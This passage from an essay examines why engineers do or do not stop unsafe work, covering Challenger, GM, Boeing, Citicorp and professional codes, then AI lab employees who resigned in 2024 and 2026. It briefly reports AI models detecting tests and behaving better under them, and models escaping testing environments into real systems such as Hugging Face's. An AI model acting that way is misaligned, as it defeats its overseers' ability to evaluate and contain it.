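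Wiblin's approach avoids some of these problems, because an employee can earn respect by objecting without resigning. But outsiders have to know who objected, and most objections are made in private. Signed letters and public statements would tell them, at some risk to the people who sign. Resigning publicly also shows outsiders who objected. By Alberto's count, Coxon's announcement drew 140 million views within about a day. An employee who stays and quietly persuades her company to delay a dangerous release may do more good than many who leave, but people she meets socially will still know only where she works.

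## Four engineering cases and the role of professional codes

Experiments isolate one influence at a time, but guilt, loyalty and fear of blame act together inside a company. Four American cases show how they combined to influence real engineers. The evidence comes from official inquiries, internal messages and the recollections of people involved, some of whom had reason to make themselves look good.

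### Challenger: objections that managers overruled

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which the company Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joint, but cold made them stiff and slow to seal it.

Some of Thiokol's engineers had worried about this for a year. Roger Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that he inspected the boosters from a cold launch in January 1985 and found that gas had blown past the main seals in two joints. The day before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Boisjoly's colleague Bob Ebeling called a meeting, and the engineers prepared 14 charts for a telephone conference with NASA that evening. They expected the seals to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch and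 recommended waiting until they were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) heard testimony about what happened next. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

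Boisjoly and Thompson objected, which counts as restraint in the sense used here. But the work stops only if an objection succeeds, and theirs failed. Sharing the decision with about ten other engineers did not weaken Boisjoly's sense that he had to act, but he had no vote.

Boisjoly says in *Telecon Meeting* that Thompson broke off his explanation when he saw the unfriendly look in Mason's eyes. Boisjoly put photographs of the damaged joints in front of the managers, received the same cold stares, and stopped arguing because he felt helpless. Disapproval therefore played some part in silencing both men, but so did the belief that nobody was listening. When NASA asked everyone on the line whether they disagreed with the new recommendation, no one spoke. Boisjoly told the commission that he respected management's right to decide once it had heard the engineers.

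Most of the other engineers in the room had said little or nothing. By Boisjoly's account, Mason later spoke to some of them and presented what they told him as support for the launch. A manager can count an engineer who keeps quiet in a meeting as a supporter, even if she considers herself neutral.

Lund gave another explanation for the reversal. NASA normally made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he could not. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of failure at one in ten. She cannot prove either that the launch is safe or that it will end in disaster. Her doubt is enough to stop the launch if safety has to be proved, but not if danger has to be proved, however strong her conscience is.

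Expected blame seems to have made at least one person more cautious. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch in conditions the rocket wasn't qualified for. He later said that he had refused to sign the launch recommendation. Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed it instead, so McDonald's refusal barely delayed NASA. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster always signed such papers.

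The objections also never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, told the commission that he had decided not to pass them on to more senior officials. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA's top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### What happened to the engineers who objected

The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* describes Ebeling that morning beating his hands on the dashboard of his car and saying that everyone was going to die. Thirty years later he still believed he should have done more. Currier's *30 Years After Explosion, Challenger Engineer Still Blames Himself* (2016) quotes a radio report in which he concluded that he had been inadequate and had not argued the data well enough. Hundreds of listeners then wrote to him, and their letters eased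 his guilt, according to MPR News' *Letters helped Challenger shuttle engineer shed 30 years of guilt* (2016).

Remorse after an accident is therefore a poor guide to who did wrong. Ebeling had done more than most to prevent the launch, yet he blamed himself for decades. Similarly, Milgram found that participants who refused to continue the shocks assigned themselves more of the responsibility than those who obeyed did.

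Boisjoly's colleagues enforced the loyalty norm after the accident, once he had given the commission his internal memos. In Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he recalls that a company president rebuked him for airing the firm's dirty laundry. Managers kept him away from NASA, and some colleagues thought his testimony was damaging the company. Several people who had stayed silent received promotions. Boisjoly went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. This is his own account, though he writes that the commission's chairman was visibly upset to hear about the new duties Thiokol had given him and McDonald.

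### Wrongdoing or accepted risk

The Rogers Commission described a flawed decision, in which managers reversed sound advice to satisfy a customer and NASA's structure kept bad news from its leaders. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept the danger over several years. Engineers found damage to the seals, looked for the cause and made a repair, and the shuttle came home. Each safe return made the next bit of damage seem more normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. "That continued until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them," she says in *Astronomy*. As Psych Safety summarises her argument, nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

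If the managers knew the danger and went ahead, they could expect to feel guilty, but that prospect was too weak to stop them. If they sincerely thought the risk was acceptable, they did not expect to feel guilty at all, which is how Gioia described his own part in the Pinto decision.

Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. After a seal failed in 1985, NASA imposed a constraint that should have stopped further launches until the problem was dealt with, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. After the accident he still told the commission that the dispute had been a matter for his level and had been resolved there. Even Boisjoly testified that certain test results had made him comfortable with flying in normal temperatures, so he too had accepted damaged seals up to a point.

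Her account fits the years before the launch better than the last evening. That evening the engineers said plainly that the cold would take the seals outside anything they had tested. Boisjoly recalls that Mason asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that nobody answered. People who regard a risk as routine have no reason to hesitate like that. It seems likely that years of success had dulled the managers' sense of danger, and that pressure from a customer overcame what was left of it.

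### General Motors: a switch and many committees

In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while someone was driving. This would stall the engine and keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. By then GM had linked the fault to at least 13 deaths, and a compensation fund it later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) examined why the company took so long to deal with the faulty ignition switch. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, and his team interviewed more than 230 people and found that engineers, lawyers and committees had considered the switch for 11 years. In November 2004, for example, engineers presented possible solutions to two committees, and neither acted. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*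 quotes his descriptions of two habits that employees had named. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan, then leaves and does nothing. In the "GM salute", a person crosses his arms and points outwards at others to show that the responsibility is theirs.

Valukas wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility," according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. He could not work out who had made the decisions. Shavell expected outsiders to have this difficulty, but Valukas's inquiry had it even with access to the company's files and staff.

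The GM ignition switch case is the clearest real example of diffusion of responsibility in engineering, but ignorance also played a large part. GM Authority (2014) reports that the engineers did not realise the airbags would fail when the switch moved, and did not treat the stalls as a safety problem. If they thought the fault only annoyed customers, they had little reason to feel guilty about it.

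GM's investigators never compared the old switch with the redesigned one. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* notes that an outside expert made that comparison while working for a lawyer who was suing the company. The expert had one question to answer and could not refer it to a committee.

One engineer's role was easy to identify, at least inside GM, but a clear record of who approved a part does not restrain anyone if nobody consults it. Ray DeGiorgio approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed, and he called it "the switch from hell". In 2006 he approved a stronger version without giving it a new part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to understand the crashes.

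The report blames committees, which is convenient for the executives above them, and Valukas was chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that he had in effect written a defence against criminal charges and left out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the group is right, some people at GM knew enough to feel guilty, and the report's talk of nods and salutes partly hides who they were.

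The role of money is also unclear. According to Automotive World, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. But *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014) quotes a passage in which he does not rule out that cost-cutting had an effect. Barra added that 15 employees had left the company and that GM had disciplined five others, so GM did eventually hold individuals responsible, more than a decade after DeGiorgio approved the switch.

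### Boeing: guilt in private messages

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a flight-control system relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. In January 2020 Boeing released 117 pages of internal messages. WTTW's *Boeing Papers Show Employees Slid 737 Max Problems Past FAA* (2020) reports that in these messages employees discussed misleading regulators about problems with the aircraft's flight simulators.

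Shepardson (2020), in *'Designed by clowns'*, reports that in February 2018, eight months before the first crash, an employee asked a colleague whether he or she would put family on a MAX, and both said they would not. In May 2018 another employee wrote that God had not forgiven them for a cover-up the year before. In the version printed in Oman Observer's *‘Designed by clowns’*, the employee added, "Cant do it one more time". In June 2018 a third employee blamed senior leaders who understood little about the business.

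The writer of the May message had little to fear from the public and still felt guilty, which supports Shavell's premise that people cannot hide from what they did. The writer also accepts responsibility for the whole act, and the sentence mentions no committee or manager. But the guilt came too late to prevent the cover-up. It may have prevented another if the writer kept to that resolution, but nobody has established whether he or she did.

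The February exchange is harder to dismiss as a passing mood. Two people thought an aircraft unfit for their own families while it was carrying other families. The messages Boeing released contain no sign that they took this further. Agreeing with a friend may even have made it easier to do nothing, since each could see that the other knew of the problem and was carrying on too.

These messages are weaker evidence about the crashes than they appear. Many are about the simulators, which Boeing said it was confident in, and not the system that caused the accidents. WTTW notes that the nature of the cover-up is unclear. Employees of any large company complain about its products and managers, and a few sentences cannot show what most of Boeing's staff thought. *'Incredibly damning' Boeing documents reveal 737 Max concerns* (Kaji, 2020) reports that the company called the messages "completely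 unacceptable".

The Boeing messages illustrate how a firm can shield its employees from public blame. They were published without names, so a reader could condemn Boeing but not the person who had written about God. Prosecutors charged one individual over the MAX, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Citicorp Center: one designer who acted

In June 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier received a call about the 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan, which he had helped design and had opened the year before. Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, describes the caller as an engineering student writing a paper. The tower stands on columns in the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. The call led LeMessurier to check what would happen if wind struck the building diagonally.

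*Citicorp Center engineering crisis*, an encyclopedia article, reports that LeMessurier found the load rose by 40 per cent in some braces and by 160 per cent at their joints. Properly welded joints would have held, but the builders had used bolts, which were cheaper and weaker, and LeMessurier's own office had approved the change. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the machine that steadied the tower, a storm strong enough to bring it down would strike about once every 16 years.

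By his own account, he considered keeping quiet, and even suicide, but decided to speak because he thought he alone had the information and the power to act on it. He told his insurers, the architect and Citicorp. Welders then strengthened the joints at night for nearly two months. According to Construction Owners' *Citicorp Tower's Hidden Flaw Nearly Doomed NYC*, the Red Cross stood by, officials drew up evacuation plans, and private forecasters watched for storms.

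Unlike the engineers at Thiokol, LeMessurier ran his own firm, so no manager could overrule him, and he could reach Citicorp's executives within days. He felt almost wholly responsible. He also had good reason to expect blame, because investigators of a collapsed skyscraper would have started with the structural engineer. The case shows that a person in sole charge may act at great risk to his career, but we cannot tell from it whether guilt or fear of exposure moved LeMessurier more.

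Neither LeMessurier nor Citicorp warned the people who worked in the tower. New York's newspapers were on strike, and according to 99% Invisible, the danger stayed secret until Morgenstern heard the story at a party and published it in 1995. Critics have said that it was wrong to hide the danger from thousands of people whose lives were at stake. The encyclopedia article gives the reply that no severe storm came and that evacuation plans were ready. The plans are a reasonable defence, but the absence of a severe storm is not, because nobody could be sure that Hurricane Ella would miss the city when it approached the East Coast at the beginning of September.

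Secrecy may nevertheless have made the disclosure easier, because LeMessurier had to face a few lawyers and bankers rather than the anger of every tenant in the building. If Ayres and colleagues are right that fear of shame makes people hide, an engineer who can confess in private to someone able to fix the fault may confess sooner, although the people in danger then get no say.

Doubts about the story have grown since. Diane Hartley, who had asked about the wind as an engineering student, says she spoke to a junior member of LeMessurier's staff and never to him. A review in the construction magazine ENR of a later book about the case says that two students played a part. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later modelled the tower with modern methods and concluded that diagonal winds were less dangerous than LeMessurier had thought. If they are right, he may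 have saved fewer lives than his admirers believe. The case is still an example of restraint, because he acted on what he had reason to think in 1978.

### Comparing the cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements from the accounts above.

| Case | Felt share | Loyalty pressure | Outside visibility | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | High among the engineers who objected | Strong, especially after the accident | Low before the launch, very high afterwards | Engineers objected, and managers overruled them |
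| GM ignition switch | Low, because many committees shared the problem | Employees were reluctant to report problems upwards | Low for about ten years | Very little until an outsider found the cause |
| Boeing 737 MAX messages | High for the writer who felt guilty, otherwise unknown | Unclear | Low, and the writers remain anonymous | None in the published messages |
| Citicorp Center | Almost complete | Weak, because he ran his own firm | Low at the time, but certain after a collapse | The designer disclosed the flaw and had it repaired |

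Sharing decisions weakened people's sense of responsibility at GM, as Shavell expected. Boisjoly, Thompson and Ebeling still felt strongly responsible in a large organisation where decisions were shared, but they lacked the authority to stop the work. An account of restraint in firms therefore has to cover who can stop the work as well as who feels bad about it.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often engineers give way, because they became famous only after something went wrong or nearly did. Suppose 1,000 engineers discover a serious danger in one year, 950 of them get it fixed quietly, and five of the other 50 dangers end in disasters with public inquiries. Someone who reads the inquiries will see five failures and no successes, although 95 per cent of the engineers did the right thing. She would see the same if only 500 had done so and five of the remaining dangers had ended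 in disaster. Citicorp, the exception, shows how easily successes can go unnoticed, because its successful repair remained unknown for 17 years and came to light through conversation at a party.

### A profession as a rival audience

An engineer may value the opinion of other members of her profession as well as that of her colleagues. Engineers at other companies understand her work and have no stake in her employer's deadline. In principle, they can judge whether work is unsafe, which ordinary outsiders cannot, and they can disapprove of it and respect someone who refuses to do it. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly its prize for scientific freedom and responsibility. The prize came two years too late to affect what he did, but other engineers could see that people outside his company approved of it.

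American engineering codes require engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", as quoted in Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*. "Paramount" means that this duty comes before the employer's interests. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers the public, the engineer must tell her employer or client of the possible consequences and notify other proper authorities.

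Thiokol's engineers fulfilled the first half of that duty. On a strict reading, the second half required one of them to bypass the company's managers and go to a more senior official at NASA before the launch. None of them did this, and Boisjoly's testimony suggests that he thought the decision had properly passed to management. Most employees would probably think the same, so codes have to state that an engineer's duty continues after that point.

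A professional code carries no penalty by itself, but licensing can add one. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer has passed examinations, gained several years of experience, and may put a personal seal on drawings. State law requires this seal for most buildings and bridges, and a state board can withdraw the licence of an engineer who seals unsafe work. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers. One was the head of the firm, who had sealed the drawings but left much of the detailed work to the other.

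A seal raises two quantities in the earlier inequality, the engineer's sense of responsibility and her chance of being blamed. In the invented example, an engineer in a firm faced pressures of 2.7 against unsafe work and 9 in favour of it. If sealing a drawing made her feel fully responsible and restored the even chance of blame she faced when working alone, the pressure against unsafe work would rise to 12 and she would refuse.

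Most American states do not require a licence for engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products, and by common estimates only about a fifth of the country's engineers have one. The engineers who worked on the shuttle boosters, the ignition switch and the 737 MAX generally did not need a licence. The Citicorp skyscraper did require a licensed engineer, and it is the only one of the four cases in which the responsible designer, LeMessurier, stopped the danger himself. With only one example, this may be a coincidence, and LeMessurier's control of his firm would explain it equally well.

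### Why most software engineers have no licence

The two largest computing societies in the United States, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. But hardly any jurisdiction requires a licence to write software, so engineers who ignore the code usually have no licence to lose.

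The exemption for manufacturers is one reason. Another is that the societies disagreed about whether licensing made sense. The ACM withdrew from work on it in 1999, arguing that the field was too young to have an agreed body of knowledge that an examination could test, and that a licence would give the public false confidence. American licensing boards introduced an examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it six years later, after only 81 people had taken it. Few engineers had a reason to get the licence because employers did not ask for it.

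These objections have some force. Engineers understand how a steel beam fails much better than how a large program does, so a board could not easily say what a competent software engineer should have foreseen. An engineer who trains AI models works in an even less settled field. But this also leaves her with no professional body that could take away her right to work, and no seal to withhold when a manager asks for her approval.

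### Whether codes change decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the effect of a code that is not tied to a licence. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM's general code of ethics, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to report a problem or how much data to collect from users.

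The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. Leaving out the few students who had not looked at the code properly did not change the result.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the situation about a duty to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first of two options, compared with 59 per cent of the others. With groups of about 50, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but the code could also have had a real effect that large. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment shows only that the code's text added little to a general appeal. Participants were also answering a questionnaire, so they had no reason to worry about disappointing colleagues or about how a professional body would respond.

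McNamara and colleagues cite research on other professions, in which some studies found that people with a code of ethics made fewer unethical choices and others found no effect. They also cite an older study by Susan Harrington of people who worked with computers, which found that codes did little to prevent misuse and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. That fits the idea that guilt depends on how much of the responsibility a person feels is theirs, which reading a list of principles may not change.

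In one of the 11 situations, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, participants had to decide whether to write software to evade a test. Across both groups, 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals chose to write it. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned that they had recognised the real case, and none of them had agreed to write the software, while 27 per cent of the other 44 students had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals might influence engineers more than codes do.

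An engineer can imagine the guilt and blame more easily from a scandal than from a principle, because a scandal involves a recognisable act, a known harm and people who went to prison. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways from those who don't, and anyone who recognised Volkswagen in the question also knew which answer would look bad. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study cannot show whether it would restrain working engineers.

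### Concern for the public among engineering students

Fellow professionals can restrain an engineer only if they care about the public themselves. The sociologist Erin Cech investigated whether engineering education encourages such concern. She followed students at four American colleges: a large state university, an elite technical school, a liberal arts college and a college that taught only engineering. NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014) reports that she surveyed more than 300 of the students.

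According to IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, Cech measured how much the students valued behaving ethically as professionals, knowing the effects of technology, knowing how people use machines, and being socially aware. Their concern for these things declined during the course. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* reports that it did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. Students also thought their programmes emphasised ethics and social issues less than technical skills, and Cech links this emphasis to their weak concern.

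Four colleges cannot represent a whole country, and the survey measured what students said was important, not what they did. Some of the decline may have come from growing older and thinking about work, which would affect students of any subject. Students may also have started with idealistic views of engineering that became more realistic. An engineer with little interest in social questions might still refuse to approve a cracked pressure vessel.

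If the decline is real, though, it limits how far a profession can counter a firm's influence on its engineers. Under the code, engineers should disapprove of colleagues who put the public at risk, but many engineers may have learned as students to regard public welfare as someone else's concern. An engineer who turns to her profession for support may then find people who admire her technical judgement but have no strong view on whether she should have gone over her manager's head.

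## What employees who saw safety problems in AI firms have done

AI engineers have no professional seal to withhold from a model they think is dangerous. They can object inside the company, speak publicly, sign a joint letter, leave, or keep quiet. Since 2024, employees of the leading AI companies have done all of these, and several have publicly explained why.

### From noticing a danger to acting on it

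Latané and Darley, the psychologists who staged the seizure over an intercom, later divided helping into five steps in *The Unresponsive Bystander* (1970). A bystander must notice that something is happening, decide that it is an emergency, take responsibility for it, work out what to do, and do it. If half of the people who reach each step complete it, only about 3 per cent help.

An AI engineer can get stuck at any of these steps. The first is difficult because some models can detect tests and may behave better as a result. Jacob Coxon, who has trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, called this "just a daily fact" of the work in an interview in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). An engineer who sees a model pass every safety test may therefore have learned little about what it will do afterwards.

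Coxon thinks staff at the two companies get stuck at different steps. In his view, people at OpenAI fail to see an emergency; Nolan quotes him as saying that they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon says people at Anthropic see it clearly but believe that if they stopped, a less careful company would get there first. If he is right, warning people about the danger might change something at OpenAI but would not at Anthropic, where staff need a reason to think that stopping would help. He is only one witness, though, and he spent just four months at Anthropic.

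### A danger that is disputed, distant and usually legal

Roger Boisjoly had seen soot behind the shuttle's seals, but many AI researchers worry most about something nobody has seen, a future system that is more capable than people, escapes their control and kills them. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI safety institute, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. It also comments that nobody can test such predictions. Two engineers who do the same work and read the same papers may therefore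 differ in whether they expect to feel guilty.

Even someone who accepts the higher figures may not feel guilt in proportion, because people can feel only so much of it. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If 10,000 people shared the responsibility equally, each would answer for 80,000 expected deaths. An engineer who tried to imagine that many deaths might stop thinking about the number.

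Taking the risk is also usually legal, since no American law forbids a company to train a model merely because its staff fear a catastrophe. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed no private information about their practices. An employee who objects to a whole industry's direction has no specific defect to show an inspector, whereas Boisjoly could tell an inquiry about a particular joint and temperature.

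Some AI dangers are more concrete. ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like ordinary engineering failures, these incidents had a date, a cause and an injured party.

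### What software engineers do about ethical concerns

Most of the evidence about less famous employees concerns software engineers in general. For *It's About Power* (2023), David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 more, across five continents, about ethical concerns they had had in their own work. These concerns ranged from bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and military uses, surveillance, advertising and privacy came up often.

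These people had more difficulty resolving problems than noticing them. Many had tried to act but found that they lacked the power to fix the problem, even though software engineers are well paid and in demand. Some could not risk losing their income or their right to stay in the country, and some worked for firms that rewarded what they objected to. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need help building collective power as well as recognising ethical issues.

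These engineers felt guilt, which is on the left side of the inequality from earlier sections, but the private gain from going along (B) and the loss from breaking ranks (L) on the right side were larger. Some did object but it made no difference, a problem the inequality leaves out. The study can't show how common any of this is, because it included only people who could describe a concern. Mousicos reported a more recent study in which AI workers kept quiet to protect their reputations, which suggests that silence is common in AI too.

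### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he added. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 6.1 million people viewed that post. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

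Leike objected first and then resigned, which is the usual order of Hirschman's two options, voice and exit. He had been doing research meant to make OpenAI's products safer, rather than building the products he complained about, so his resignation took that research away from the company he thought needed it. OpenAI dissolved his team, and by the end of the month Leike was working on the same problem at Anthropic.

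Other people left at about the same time. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy, resigned hours before Leike and Sutskever left, so she was probably not following their example. Daniel Kokotajlo no longer trusted the leadership to manage systems more intelligent than people. William Saunders compared the company to the Titanic.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. The signatories asked companies to let employees raise concerns about risk without being punished. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

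All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, signed openly and said he had nothing to warn about at his own employer. The people with the most reason to speak apparently felt least able to do so openly. Signing did not commit any of them to stop working, because the letter was about the freedom to object, not any particular project.

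### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and left to study poetry. Inshorts' *Anthropic's safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns, warns of 'world in peril'* quotes his letter, in which he blamed the peril on AI, biological weapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our ...".

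Sharma's letter comes closer to expressing guilt than anything else these employees published, because he described people failing to live up to their own standards. But he did not name a decision or a product, so it is unclear whether he thought he had taken part in unsafe work or only felt that he was living in the wrong way.

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its safety efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened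 or the whole industry slowed down, and he did not want to take part in the rush.

Coxon therefore left two companies for related reasons. Engineers with a troubled conscience often look for a more careful employer, which may be enough if they object to how their old company worked. It was not enough for Coxon, because he had come to object to the race itself. Unlike Leike and Sharma, he had worked on making models more capable, so by leaving he stopped doing the work he thought was dangerous.

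He was two months short of the six months' service he needed for his Anthropic shares to begin vesting. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised in the same post, so he would lose money if his warning hurt the industry. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, though he could still be mistaken.

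Much of his post appealed to other researchers. According to Fortune, he asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". He did not ask them all to resign. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought conditions could change because he believed the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies to control their pace more achievable. The two companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report on ABC11. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

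Two safety researchers from Google DeepMind announced their departures within a week of Coxon's post. DNA India reports that Josh Engels had left three weeks earlier for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He had enjoyed his job and turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought there was a real possibility that AI would cause serious harm within five years, and wanted to study how systems come to behave in ways nobody intended. Bilal Chughtai wrote that he was "extremely concerned by the default trajectory of this technology". He planned to help more people work on reducing the risk.

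Neither man said he had done anything wrong at Google. Engels explained his resignation in terms of where he could be most useful. A person can leave for that reason without feeling guilty, so his resignation is evidence of concern for the public but not of conscience in the narrower sense used here.

David Robinson published his reasons for leaving OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He called for "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Bloomberg, reposted by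 LampLighter in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wanted companies to use several layers of protection, as nuclear power plants do, so that one human error does not cause a disaster.

Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, and blamed the pace at which the company moves from one launch to the next. If he is right, making them feel guiltier would achieve little unless they also had more time. His own position had been awkward because a safety report tells the public about a model's dangers but also accompanies the launch, and a careful author can make an incautious launch look more respectable.

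OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that OpenAI also said it does not hesitate to pause training or delay launches when necessary. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but TechCrunch, cited by Bot Mutiny, reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

### Agreeing with the critic and staying

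Coxon's colleagues treated him differently from how Thiokol's staff had treated Boisjoly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at over 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI systems far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

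Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". He stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. The loyalty norm seems to have been weak here, at least for general warnings about the industry. Revealing a specific fault in an unreleased model would test that norm more severely.

Hubinger and Marks both told the public something important in their posts and went on with their jobs. Staying can be a reasonable choice for a safety researcher, as defenders of such jobs argue. But the posts count as restraint, in the sense used here, only if they changed what somebody did.

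Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is his impression, not a survey finding. At Morton Thiokol, the most worried people had no vote on the night before Challenger's launch. If Marks is right, the most worried people at AI companies already have the most authority, so giving worried people more authority would not be enough.

Hubinger and Marks also drew criticism for their honesty. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found their replies more shocking than the resignation. Outsiders could condemn the two by name because they had volunteered their opinions, but could not identify colleagues who agreed and kept quiet. If this happens often, worried employees will learn from public disapproval to stay silent, even if the critics want them to speak up.

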